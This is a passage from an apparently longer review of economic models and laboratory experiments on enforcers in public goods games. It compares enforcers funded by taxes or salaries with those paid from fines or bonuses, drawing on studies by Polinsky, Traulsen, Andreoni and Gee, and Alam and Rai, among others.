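Their main objection is that enforcers paid this way would catch too many offenders. Catching people is expensive, so it can make sense for a government to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. A one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000 has the same expected cost to an offender as a certain fine of 100, and needs far less policing. But private enforcers would earn 1,000 from each conviction, so they would hire more investigators until a conviction cost them 1,000 on average. This would push the chance of being caught above the level the government wanted.

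In the five-player illustration, by contrast, doubling the fine halves the punishers' average share of the population. Every player saves the same 0.4 by defecting, so when fines are larger, fewer punishers are enough to cancel that gain, and defectors stop multiplying sooner.

The government could tax the enforcers' income to discourage excessive enforcement. Landes and Posner note that this would bring back bribery, since the offender and the enforcer could settle privately on a sum between what the enforcer would keep after tax and the full fine. Competition would limit the problem somewhat, because a second enforcer could still prosecute an offender who had bribed the first.

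Offenders might also collect their own fines. In one example, a thief takes property worth $10 and faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine, so the expected punishment is $10. If the thief can always confess just before being caught and claim the reward, the thief loses only the $10 that must go back to the victim, and the expected punishment falls to 10 cents.

Enforcers could invent offences, frame innocent people or wait for an attempted crime to be completed because that would pay them more. Landes and Posner doubt that this would happen more often than under public enforcement, partly because a false case is usually more expensive to win than a true one.

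### When deterrence bankrupts the enforcer

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached the opposite conclusion about very harmful offences. Private firms must at least cover their costs, and fine revenue approaches zero as deterrence becomes complete. A public agency can run at a loss to prevent serious harm. This reasoning applies even when private enforcement is cheaper.

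One of his examples, scaled here to a maximum fine of 100, illustrates this. People's gains from an offence are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they commit it if their gain is more than they expect to pay in fines. Catching every offender would cost 25 per head of population, and catching half would cost half as much.

If competing enforcers catch 75% of offenders, the expected fine is 75, which deters three quarters of the population. The remaining quarter offend, and their fines come to 18.75 per head, which exactly covers the cost of enforcement. More enforcement would cost more and bring in less, so competing enforcers stop at 75%. Deterring everyone would cost 25 per head and bring in no fines.

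Whether 75% is too much or too little depends on how much harm each offence does. When the harm is below 100 and these enforcers are worth using, they catch more people than an ideal public agency would. Above 100, they catch too few, and at 125 or more the agency would deter everyone. Landes and Posner's argument about excessive enforcement and Polinsky's about insufficient enforcement are therefore compatible, since they apply to different levels of harm.

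In Polinsky's basic model, enforcers bear a cost even when nobody offends. His example of such "stand-by" costs, which correspond to G_P in the public goods game, is policemen on street corners. Enforcement can settle at a stable level in his model because people differ in how much they gain from offending. In the five-player illustration, everyone gains the same amount, so the population cycles instead. In both cases, some people still offend when enforcers are paid from fines.

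A single private enforcer does even less than competing firms because it considers how deterrence would reduce the number of offenders who pay it fines. Each competing firm ignores its own small effect on that number. In Polinsky's example, the monopolist catches only 37.5% of offenders. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later study of enforcers rewarded for each detection, strengthens the argument that enforcers may avoid close monitoring because they expect deterrence to reduce their revenue.

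When enforcers compete, paying them more than the fine for each conviction can correct the shortfall. In the example, deterring 90% of people would require a bounty of 250 per conviction, but each offender pays only 100. Somebody else has to provide the other 150, and Polinsky warns that so large a payment would encourage enforcers to fabricate offences. A monopolist would never choose to deter more than half the population, however large the bounty, because the number of people caught is highest when half the population offends.

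## Will people pay for an enforcer, and do contributions rise?

Punishers in the models can collect the tax by assumption. Experiments can test whether people would choose to pay for enforcement, but few use the arrangement in Lee and colleagues' model. In most, each player decides whether to pay and a computer applies the fines, so no player earns a wage for punishing or stops contributing in order to punish.

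A brief search found no experiment that combines a compulsory tax with a live punisher from outside the public goods game. Two experiments each have one of these features. In one, groups could vote for a fee that every member then had to pay, but the punishment was automatic. In the other, a live outsider punished players, but the players could refuse to pay.

### Paying for a police force in advance

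Three experiments let players fund a police force before they knew whether anyone would defect. Each compared a force that fines only defectors with one that also fines players who haven't paid for it.

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski tested whether players would rather pay for an enforcer or punish each other directly. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2015), Zhang, Li and colleagues let 238 students in Vienna move between games with different rules. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues compared individual choice with majority voting among 125 students in Kiel.

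| | Traulsen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hilbe and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 20 groups of 5 | 18 groups of 12 to 14 | 25 groups of 5 |
| Rounds analysed | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Contribution | €0.50, multiplied by 3.1 and shared by all players | 1 unit, multiplied by 3 and shared by the other players | €0.50, multiplied by 3.1 and shared by all players |
| Price of funding the police | €0.50 each | 0.5 units each | About €0.50 for a lone payer, or €0.15 each if all five pay |
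| Fine | €1 for every player who funds the police | 1 unit for every player who funds the police | €1 per offence, however many players pay |
| Income from staying out of the game | €0.40 | 0.5 units | €0.40 |

### Few people pay unless non-payers face a fine

In six of Traulsen and colleagues' groups, the only means of punishment was a police force that fined only defectors. Players rarely paid for it during the first ten rounds. Most contributed to the common pool anyway, about as often as players in six other groups who could punish each other directly.

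The Vienna groups did worse. In nine of them, the police fined only defectors. The share of players choosing the game with a police fund fell from 31% in the first round to 19% in the last, and only 54 of the 1,149 decisions in that game included a payment to the fund. Across all the games on offer, about three quarters of players contributed at first, but half of them later stopped contributing.

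Fining non-payers reversed the trend. In the other nine Vienna groups, the share choosing the game with a police fund rose from 36% to 63%. Players in that game paid for the police in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions. Six of the nine groups settled on it for the last ten rounds, and the other three settled on peer punishment. Over the whole experiment, players in the nine groups contributed in 88% of their decisions, compared with 49% in the groups whose police ignored non-payers.

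Hilbe and colleagues found a similar difference when each group tried both systems. Fining non-payers raised the share of players who contributed from 61% to 97%, and average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 per round.

People paid to avoid the fines. In Traulsen and colleagues' game, a player who skipped the €0.50 payment when the other four had paid would lose €4. The payment was nominally voluntary, but it worked like a compulsory tax once most of the group paid.

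The Vienna experiment also provides some evidence for the assumption that people copy whoever earns more. About 71% of the players who switched strategy moved to one that was currently earning more in their group. The conditions encouraged such switches, because players saw what every strategy earned and had only 15 seconds to decide.

### The price of too many payers

Players can pay for far more enforcement than they need. In Traulsen and colleagues' game, each player earns €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody pays for the police. If everyone also pays for the police, each earns €0.55, only €0.15 more than they would earn by staying out.

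One person paying the enforcer would have been enough to deter defection. A contributor gets back €0.31 of each €0.50, so defecting saves only €0.19, much less than the €1 fine a defector faces when one person pays. When all five paid, the other four payments cost the group €2 per round for deterrence it didn't need. People made these payments to avoid being fined themselves.

When the police were the only means of punishment, fining non-payers increased contributions but cut average earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51. Traulsen and colleagues note that these groups would have earned more by switching from the police to peer punishment. Yet when eight other groups had both options, most members paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds. No more than two players in a group used peer punishment in any of those rounds.

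All the groups played ten rounds without fines for non-payers before playing fifteen with them, so practice might have contributed to the change. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because the groups with only peer punishment played in the same order and their behaviour hardly changed.

Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police more expensive than they needed to be. With cheap police, they couldn't have told whether players wanted the most stable system or the most profitable one. In the Kiel experiment, the payers split a nearly fixed total cost for the police. If all five paid, the police cost €0.75 per group instead of €2.50, and fining non-payers made groups richer.

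The same distinction applies to a tax. If a tax pays for a fixed number of guards, each person pays less when there are more taxpayers, as in Kiel. The tax-funded models put no such limit on the number of punishers.

### Would people vote for a tax they can't avoid?

After trying both kinds of police, the players in Kiel chose between them for a final 15 rounds. In ten groups, players chose individually in every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other 15 groups, players voted once by secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to everyone for all 15 rounds.

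All ten groups whose members chose individually had earned more in the earlier rounds when non-payers faced fines. Even so, in eight of these groups most players at first chose the police that did not fine non-payers. In questionnaires afterwards, players said they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair, making the police unnecessary. None of these groups cooperated through all 15 rounds without paying for police. Support for fining non-payers rose from 20% of choices in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five.

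Under majority voting, by contrast, 12 of the 15 groups chose from the start to fine non-payers. Groups that voted earned an average of €0.86 per round, compared with €0.64 for groups whose members chose individually.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest two reasons. The vote was binding for 15 rounds, which may have made people think further ahead, and it bound everyone else, so nobody had to accept the obligation alone. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered more. But it shows that people may want a compulsory payment even if they wouldn't commit to one alone.

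*Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) came closer to offering a choice between police and no police, which the ballot above did not offer. Its experiment is also the nearest match to a uniform tax. Before each of six phases, groups voted between two of three systems: automatic fines, peer punishment and no punishment. According to Zhang and colleagues, fixed groups of five played 24 rounds. If a majority chose automatic fines, every member paid the same fixed fee, whether or not anyone defected.

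Markussen and colleagues varied the fee and the fine. The fee was either 10% or 40% of what each player could gain from full cooperation, and the fine was either large enough to make defecting unprofitable or too small to do so. In the five-player example used earlier, where each player could gain 2, the fees would be 0.2 and 0.8, and a deterrent fine would have to exceed 0.4.

A selfish player should vote for a deterrent fine whether the fee is 10% or 40%, since even the higher fee leaves 60% of the gain. Most groups adopted deterrent fines when the fee was 10%, but most chose peer punishment when it was 40%. The fee influenced votes at least as much as whether the fine was large enough to deter.

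The voters didn't necessarily make a mistake. Many players in this experiment were willing to punish at their own expense, and they mostly punished free-riders, so peer punishment was a better alternative than theory predicts. Even when the cheap and effective fines were available, a substantial number of groups chose peer punishment in their last vote.

In *State or nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let groups design their own system of fines. These systems were popular and efficient when they cost nothing to set up, but peer punishment was more popular and more efficient when they carried a fixed cost.

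### The hired gun

An enforcer can be much cheaper if it has to punish only one person. In *Gun For Hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) tested such an enforcer, a computer rule they call a "hired gun". It fines only the lowest contributor, by just enough to leave that player slightly worse off than the second-lowest.

Groups of four played the game. Each player had five tokens and could keep them for $3 each or put them in a common pool, where each token paid $2 to each of the four players. Contributing a token cost the giver a net $1 but brought the group $8. With no enforcer, selfish players would contribute nothing and earn $15 each, although they would earn $40 each if everyone contributed all five tokens.

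If the group has hired the enforcer, the lowest contributor loses $3, plus another $3 for each token by which they fall short of the second-lowest contributor. Players who tie for lowest all pay. If everyone gives the same amount but less than five tokens, each loses $3. If everyone gives five, nobody pays.

Suppose the four players contribute 1, 3, 5 and 5 tokens. The pool pays each of them $28. Before the fine, the player who gave 1 token has $40, including $12 for the tokens they kept, and the player who gave 3 has $34. The lowest contributor is fined $3 for each of the two tokens they gave less than the next-lowest player, plus another $3. The fine totals $9 and leaves them with $31.

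That player can do better by giving 4 tokens, just enough to pass the player who gave 3. The other player then becomes the lowest contributor and has the same reason to give more. The table shows these moves without the hiring stage.

| Contributions | Lowest contributor's earnings before the fine | Fine | Earnings after the fine | What that player could earn by giving more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
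| 1, 3, 5, 5 | $40 | $9 | $31 | $37 by giving 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | $40 | $6 | $34 | $38 by giving 5 |
| 4, 5, 5, 5 | $41 | $6 | $35 | $40 by giving 5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | $40 | None | $40 | Nothing more to give |

The same process applies when nobody contributes. All four players are fined $3 and end with $12, but a player who gives one token escapes the fine and ends with $14. Whenever all four give the same number of tokens below five, any one of them can avoid the $3 fine by giving one more token at a net cost of $1. The only stable outcome is for everyone to give five tokens, and then nobody is fined.

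This argument holds only if players expect others to reason the same way and if the enforcer knows exactly what everyone contributed. In the experiment, the computer had this information at no cost.

### Who paid for the gun?

Hiring the gun cost $2 per group. Before each round, every player had four 25-cent tokens and could put any number of them into a hiring fund. If the group raised at least $2, it hired the gun and lost any excess. If it raised less, everyone got their money back.

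An equal share was 50 cents, but any two players could cover the whole cost. The refund removed the risk of paying for nothing, although players could still hope that others would pay. Selfish players should be willing to pay a great deal, since hiring the enforcer raises predicted earnings from $15 to $40.

Andreoni and Gee recruited 144 people to play 20 rounds, with new groups in every round. In one treatment, players had ten rounds with no punishment, then ten in which their group could hire an enforcer. Groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time. In another treatment, players had ten rounds of peer punishment, in which a player could pay $1 to take $3 from someone else, then ten rounds with both options. These groups hired the enforcer 72% of the time.

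Free-riding on the fee was a smaller problem than overpaying. Groups that hired the enforcer spent an average of $2.68, about a third more than the $2 required, and paid exactly $2 only 12% of the time.

Andreoni and Gee compared these groups with others that had only peer punishment in the last ten rounds. All amounts in the table are averages per player per round.

| First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Tokens contributed, out of 5 | Cost of punishment | Earnings |
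| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
| No punishment | Option to hire the gun | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and the option to hire | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |

The option to hire an enforcer raised earnings by about 15% in the first comparison and 40% in the second. In the first, average contributions were almost the same as under peer punishment, so nearly all of the gain came from spending less on punishment. In the second, contributions rose as well.

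When the gun was the only form of punishment, groups spent 74 cents for each dollar it took from a player, compared with 33 cents under peer punishment. They still saved money overall because they needed far fewer fines.

In the groups without peer punishment, players contributed an average of 4.74 tokens when their group hired an enforcer and only 0.71 when it failed to. The lower figure was less than half of what players contributed in the opening rounds, when no one could be punished.

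Groups that hired the gun may have been more cooperative to begin with. To check this, Andreoni and Gee ran sessions in which they imposed the gun on players, and found no significant difference in earnings. The comparison had only a few sessions and could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is some evidence that an enforcer can work even if people haven't chosen it, which matters for a compulsory tax.

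### When the money runs short

The police and the hired gun always had enough money to punish every offender their rules covered. A real enforcer may have to choose between punishing people who don't contribute and punishing people who don't pay for enforcement. In *Does the order of punishment matter?*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) found that when money is scarce, punishing the non-payers first produces more cooperation.

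Their groups of four played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each player then received nine more tokens and could give any number of them to a punishment fund. The computer used the fund to take tokens from the worst offender until that player had none left, then moved on to the next. It never punished players for their pool contribution if they had given all 20 tokens, or for their fund contribution if they had given all nine.

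In the first experiment, with 172 students, each token in the fund could remove one token from an offender. Even if everyone paid in full, the fund held only 36 tokens. A player who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed theirs would have 44, so punishing that player would empty the fund. If the computer started with people who hadn't contributed, it often had no tokens left to punish people who hadn't paid into the fund, so they could safely skip the payment.

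Punishing non-payers first solved this problem. People paid more into the fund, and enough money remained to punish those who didn't contribute to the common pool. Contributions to the pool were higher than under any of the other three rules, which punished non-contributors first, non-contributors only or non-payers only. When the computer punished only non-payers, people paid into the fund but contributed little to the pool.

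The extra cooperation didn't make groups richer. They spent more on punishment and kept paying into the fund after everyone had started contributing, much as the players in Traulsen and colleagues' study had done.

In a second experiment, with 116 students, each token in the fund could remove three tokens from offenders, so a full fund could now remove 108, enough to punish several people. The order then made no difference to support or contributions. Rules that punished both offences still produced more support and higher contributions than a rule that punished only non-contributors. A community that can barely afford its enforcer would therefore do well to collect the tax first, while a better-funded one needs to worry less about the order.

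### A live enforcer who keeps what is left

Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gave any money not spent on punishment to a leader, who could decide whom to punish. The leader was a participant who didn't contribute to the common pool or receive a share of it. Of the experiments described here, this one has the punisher most like Lee and colleagues'.

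Each group had five followers and one leader, and played 15 rounds. Followers received 100 tokens and contributed either all or none of them. The pool was doubled and shared among the followers, so contributing cost a follower a net 60 tokens. Followers then decided whether to give the leader another 20 tokens. The leader could spend tokens in steps of 20, each taking 40 tokens from a follower, and keep the rest.

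When all five followers paid, the leader had 120 tokens to spend, including 20 of their own. Deterring a defector took two punishment steps, which cost the leader 40 tokens, because one step would remove less than the 60 tokens saved by defecting. The leader could therefore deter up to three defectors in a round. One step was enough to deter a follower from withholding the 20-token payment.

Contributions averaged above 80% in 8 of the 27 groups with paid leaders, but in none of the 18 groups whose leaders received money only from the experimenters. Average contributions still didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements, because groups with paid leaders tended to contribute either a lot or very little.

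Groups whose leaders punished both defectors and followers who refused to pay the leader contributed more than the other groups with paid leaders, and both leaders and followers earned more. The cause is less clear, because leaders chose their own style of punishment. Ozono and colleagues also put leaders in this category only if they had punished each kind of offender at least once, which depended partly on how their followers behaved.

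People may also hand over power instead of money. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could give another group member their power to punish. Peer punishment alone failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when players who didn't want to punish gave their power to those who did.

### How good is punishment without an enforcer?

The case for paying an enforcer depends partly on how well people manage without one. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this so far in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*. They studied 7,100 participants under 360 conditions, pairing each game that allowed peer punishment with an otherwise identical one that didn't. They varied 14 features at once, including the number of players, the number of rounds and whether people could talk.

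The effect of peer punishment on welfare ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the conditions. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Alsobay and colleagues measure welfare on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone does, with nothing spent on punishment. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but welfare fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second set, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though this drop might be due to chance.

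The largest loss is better established than the largest gain. Alsobay and colleagues ran each condition only once in the first set, so they had to group similar conditions to estimate the range. In the second set, they repeated each condition 8 to 12 times. The worst result was again a 44% loss, but the best was a 29% gain.

Whether players could talk predicted how well punishment would work better than any other feature of the game. Ignoring it increased the prediction error by 60%, more than three times the effect of ignoring any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The damage a punishment did relative to its cost, which researchers have studied much more, hardly helped to predict the outcome.

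These findings make it harder to generalise from the hired gun's 15% to 40% gain. Andreoni and Gee's players joined a new group every round, so they couldn't build up an understanding with one another. The players in Vienna and Kiel weren't allowed to talk. People who share a pasture or a fishery usually can talk, so peer punishment may work better for them than it did in these experiments, and an enforcer would then add less. But talking might also help people agree on an enforcer and supervise one. Alsobay and colleagues tested only peer punishment, so their results can't settle this.

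### How far do these results support a compulsory levy?

The experiments support making payment compulsory once a group has decided to have an enforcer. When people could skip the payment without penalty, most police funds stayed nearly empty. The hired gun was an exception, but it was very cheap, and players got their money back if too few paid.

The experiments give weaker support to the idea that people will accept a levy at any price below its benefits. The table shows each person's share of the cost as a percentage of what that person stands to gain from full cooperation, calculated from the prices in each experiment and assuming that everyone pays equally.

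| Experiment | Cost as a share of the gain | What groups did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreoni and Gee | 2% | Hired the enforcer 72% to 85% of the time |
| Markussen and colleagues, low fee | 10% | Most adopted automatic fines if these were large enough to deter |
| Hilbe and colleagues, majority vote | 14% | 12 of 15 voted to fine non-payers |
| Zhang and colleagues, non-payers fined | 25% | 6 of 9 settled on funding the police |
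| Markussen and colleagues, high fee | 40% | Most chose peer punishment instead |
| Traulsen and colleagues, non-payers fined | 48% | Most members paid in 87.5% of late rounds when both systems were available |

The pattern across the experiments suggests that support weakens as enforcement takes more of the gain, but the experiments differ in many other ways, and only Markussen and colleagues varied the price alone. Traulsen and colleagues' players paid the highest price, but they couldn't vote on whether non-payers should face fines. Their behaviour shows that people can keep paying a levy even when the group would be better off without it, so high compliance isn't evidence that a levy is worth its cost.

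The cost of tax-paid punishers could be a serious problem in Lee and colleagues' model. In the earlier well-mixed example with a punishment cost of 0.70, about 90% of the gain from full cooperation is lost. Doubling the fine and halving the tax reduces the loss to 36%, which is still close to the price at which most of Markussen and colleagues' groups preferred peer punishment. A community could lower the cost by limiting the number of punishers, as Ozono and colleagues did when they gave each group a single leader.

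The assumption that a paid outsider will punish defectors has the least experimental support. The automatic police in Kiel got 97% of players to contribute when they also fined non-payers. With live leaders, 19 of the 27 groups that could pay them averaged 80% or less. The two experiments used different games, and followers could refuse to pay their leader, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of replacing a computer with a person. But a compulsory levy would guarantee the leader's income without giving the leader any new reason to punish defectors.

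## Does the source of a punisher's pay change how people behave?

In the models, a fine of 0.2 deters a defector equally well whether the punisher is paid from a tax or from fines. The source of pay matters only because it affects how many punishers there are. Real people may also react to the source itself. For example, a driver may suspect a parking warden who keeps the fines of writing tickets for profit, even if a warden on a fixed wage would charge the same amount.

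If that suspicion makes people less willing to contribute, or less willing to help the punisher, fine-funded punishment has a drawback that the payoff formulas leave out. A tax would then have an advantage apart from keeping the punisher's income steady.

### Salary or penalties

*Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of punisher directly. In its laboratory public goods game, "citizens" chose how much to contribute, and an "authority" could then pick one of them to punish. The other citizens could help or hinder the authority. Some authorities received a fixed salary, while others personally benefited from the penalties they collected.

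Dickson and colleagues treat citizens' choice to help or hinder the authority as a behavioural measure of its legitimacy. People may contribute only because they fear a penalty, whatever they think of the person imposing it. Citizens whom the authority hasn't picked aren't facing punishment, so their help is better evidence than contributions that they accept its power as rightful.

Dickson and colleagues found that when citizens could see the authority's decisions clearly, they were more willing to help an authority on a fixed salary than one who benefited from penalties. Citizens could have selfish reasons to help, since everyone with a share of the pool gains if punishment raises contributions, but the result held after controlling for their material incentives.

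When the decisions were harder to see, salaried authorities lost support but those who profited from penalties did not, so the salary's advantage shrank. One explanation is that a salary removes an obvious reason for suspicion, but citizens still want to know whom the authority is punishing. They already have less trust in an authority who profits from penalties, so hiding its decisions makes less difference. If so, a community that pays its punishers from a tax but does not let citizens see their decisions loses some of the support that a salary could bring.

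Lee and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of help. Its punishers find every defector in the group at a fixed cost. Real guards depend on people to report offences and answer questions, and obstruction raises the cost of their work. In the earlier well-mixed example, nobody would contribute if obstruction raised the cost of punishing from 0.70 to 0.80. Punishers paid from fines of 0.2 couldn't survive that increase either, and they are more likely to face it.

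### What a fine tells people

People can also learn about a rule from seeing someone fined. A newcomer to a village who sees a herder fined for grazing too early learns that the village forbids this and takes the rule seriously. If the newcomer knows that the warden earns money from every fine, the fine is weaker evidence of this, because the warden had another reason to impose it.

Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, used a sender–receiver game, in which one player sends another a message that may be a lie. When people knew that the enforcer could profit from punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment had much less influence on behaviour. Xiao suggests that the disapproval a punishment expresses may matter more than its effect on incentives.

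People may be right to discount punishments by someone who profits from punishing. In *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, Xiao and Tan let an independent third party see whether a sender had lied before deciding whether to punish. Most third parties who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the sender had lied, though this changed when they had to explain their decisions. If honest and dishonest senders are equally likely to be punished, people can't tell from a punishment whether the sender lied.

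Both experiments concern lying, so they don't show how much people would contribute to a common pool. They are relevant to fine-funded punishment because their enforcers could gain from punishing, but neither experiment tested paying enforcers a salary.

### The same penalty with a different motive

Profit can change both how often punishers punish and how people interpret the punishment. In *Norm-signalling punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) separated these effects by keeping the penalty the same and varying only who could benefit from it.

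In their three-player game, Player B chooses between a communal project, which pays everyone equally, and an exclusive project, which pays B and one other player more and leaves the third with less. Before B chooses, Player A decides whether to attach a £2 fee to the exclusive project.

| | Communal project | Exclusive project, no fee | Exclusive project with fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player B | £8 | £12 | £10 |
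| The other included player | £8 | £12 | £10 |
| The excluded player | £8 | £6 | £6 |

In the self-serving version, the excluded player is A, who earns £2 more if the fee leads B to choose the communal project. In the other-regarding version, the excluded player is a bystander, C, while A shares in the exclusive project and loses money by discouraging it. B faces the same payoffs in both versions and always earns at least £2 more from the exclusive project.

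Nosenzo and colleagues analysed data from 883 online participants in the United Kingdom. Those in B's position said what they would do with and without a fee.

| | Chose communal without a fee | Chose communal with a fee | Switched to communal because of the fee | Switched away from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee could benefit the punisher | 47.2% | 47.9% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Fee could benefit only a bystander | 38.5% | 55.4% | 20.9% | 4.1% |

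The self-serving fee appears to have had no effect on average because two opposite reactions almost cancelled out. About one person in seven became more generous when A imposed the fee, and nearly as many became less generous. The fee that protected a bystander rarely made people less generous.

Before learning that they would be bystanders, the players in C's position rated how appropriate each project was on a five-point scale. Nosenzo and colleagues measured the stigma attached to the exclusive project as the difference between the two ratings. A self-serving fee reduced it from 1.75 to 0.73, while an other-regarding fee barely changed it, from 1.44 to 1.38. The players also guessed how others had rated the projects. When stigma was measured from these guesses, the self-serving fee reduced it from 1.76 to 0.62, and the other-regarding fee increased it from 1.11 to 1.41.

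A simple formula connects these ratings to the choices. If S is the stigma, k is how much B cares about it and f is the fee, B's net benefit from the exclusive project is

4 − f − kS

B chooses the communal project if kS is at least 4 without a fee, or at least 2 with the £2 fee. The fee therefore encourages B to choose the communal project unless it also cuts the stigma by more than half. The self-serving fee cut stigma by an average of 58% on one measure and 65% on the other, so the formula can account for the people who reacted perversely.

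This result may not apply to punishers who keep the fines. Nobody receives the £2 fee, so even the self-serving punisher gains only if B behaves better. A punisher who keeps fines gains when people behave badly, which seems a worse motive, but Nosenzo and colleagues didn't test it.

Much like A in the self-serving version, Lee and colleagues' tax-paid punishers profit when fines make others contribute, because they take a share of the common pool. Players might therefore resent fines from these punishers even though the wage comes from a tax. The live leader in Ozono and colleagues' experiment received no share of the pool, and so had a less obvious personal interest in contributions.

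Player B could also defend the exclusive project because it raises the three players' total earnings from £24 to £30, whereas free-riding in a public goods game lowers the group's total. Some people who resisted the self-serving fee may have thought that A was preventing the group from earning more.

### A bonus for every punishment

Alam and Rai (2025) found in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* that paying punishers could make people less generous before anyone had experienced a punishment. Most of their nine main studies used or described the same three-player game. Player 1 receives $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to Player 2. Player 3 can then take money from Player 1, regardless of what Player 1 chose.

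In the first study, 950 people played once as Player 1. Some had no punisher. Others had a punisher who could remove $5 or $10, and some of these players learned that the punisher would receive a bonus for doing so, but not how large it would be. About 58% shared when there was no punisher, 59% when the punisher was unpaid and 49% when the punisher would get a bonus. The size of the threatened punishment made no significant difference.

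In a second study, 668 people played 12 rounds, and nobody had the same partner in consecutive rounds. Sharing declined over the first four rounds, which had no punishers. It then held steady when players faced unpaid punishers and fell further when they faced paid ones. The bonus this time was 5 cents per punishment, and Player 1 still didn't know the amount.

The bonus led punishers to punish selfish players more often, but also to punish players who had shared more often. The last two columns below show the observed punishment rates applied to a $10 penalty.

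| Punisher | Punished players who kept everything | Punished players who shared | Player 1's average after keeping | Player 1's average after sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid | 51% | 8% | $14.90 | $9.20 |
| Paid a bonus | 72% | 23% | $12.80 | $7.70 |

Keeping the money was more profitable than sharing it in both cases, by $5.70 with an unpaid punisher and $5.10 with a paid one. Because the bonus slightly narrowed this gap, a player who cared only about money should have been no less willing to share when the punisher was paid, but sharing fell.

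The same rates imply that a punishment is weaker evidence of selfishness when the punisher receives a bonus. If half of all players share, a player punished by an unpaid punisher has been selfish about 86% of the time, compared with 76% for a player punished by a paid one. But this can't fully explain the drop in sharing, because sharing dropped in the first round with paid punishers, before players had seen how those punishers behaved.

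In a third study, Alam and Rai removed the unfair punishments. The 994 participants played eight rounds as Player 1, believing they faced either a paid or an unpaid punisher. The punisher was actually a program that always took $10 from those who kept everything and never took anything from those who shared. Sharing increased over time in both groups, but the gap between them didn't close.

That design gave players a perfect punisher but no financial reason to share, since they ended every round with $10 whichever option they chose. Motives and norms should matter most in this setting. In the public goods models, a large enough fine makes contributing more profitable than defecting, so people may contribute even if they distrust the punisher. Eight rounds also gave the punisher little time to earn a reputation, compared with the years a village guard might have.

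### When a rule protects those who share

The mistrust was not permanent. An early version of the paper, *Incentivized punishment destabilizes cooperation*, reports that cooperation recovered only when people learned that the incentives applied only to punishing selfish behaviour. The final paper also reports a recovery, but describes a stricter rule. In a study of 1,011 people, some learned that Player 3 could punish them only if they kept all the money.

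Letting Player 3 punish only selfish players made people more willing to share whether or not the punisher was paid, but the effect was much larger with a paid punisher. When Player 3 could punish anyone, the odds that Player 1 would share were about twice as high with an unpaid punisher as with a paid one. Under the selfish-only rule, Alam and Rai's estimates imply almost no difference between the two.

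The rule protects people who share and makes clear to everyone that the purpose of punishment is to discourage selfishness. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they can't say how much each effect contributes to the recovery. A separate survey suggests that pay affects how people understand the game. When 403 people imagined playing it, 72% of those who imagined a paid punisher thought it was about maximising earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

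This result suggests that a community could let its guards keep the fines without losing cooperation, as long as people trusted that guards couldn't fine anyone who obeyed the rules. Lee and colleagues' model assumes this guarantee, and the experiment built it into the rules of the game. A real community would have to enforce it, which Alam and Rai describe as a second-order problem of its own.

### People choose the bonus anyway

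People don't seem to foresee these effects. Alam and Rai asked 399 people in the role of Player 2 to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most. The participants' expected earnings depended on how often Player 1 had shared in the first study.

| Choice | Share who chose it | Expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid punisher | 42.5% | $4.87 |
| Unpaid punisher | 24.5% | $5.93 |
| No punisher | 33% | $5.84 |

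Most people who chose a paid punisher also wanted the one who could take $10. This was the most popular choice but the least profitable, with expected earnings of $4.73, about a fifth less than with no punisher.

Another study asked 286 people to predict how the game would go. The great majority expected punishers to increase sharing and bonuses to increase punishment, and 63% concluded that Player 2 would earn more with a paid punisher. Bonuses did lead to more punishment, but Player 1 did not respond to them as people had expected.

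Some of the error may come from seeing the game from only one side. When 398 people imagined playing with a paid punisher, those in Player 1's position trusted the punisher less than those in Player 2's position did. They were also less likely to think that punishing selfish players mattered more than sparing fair ones. In a public goods game, every player can both benefit from punishment and be punished, so players might judge a bonus more accurately. But a community whose members always contribute and never expect to be fined could easily make the same mistake as Player 2.

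Participants voted for automatic fines in Markussen and colleagues' experiment and for fining non-payers in Hilbe and colleagues'. Both systems raised contributions, so the voters had good reason to support them. A vote to pay live guards by results would be weaker evidence that paying them this way works.

### Does payment put punishers off?

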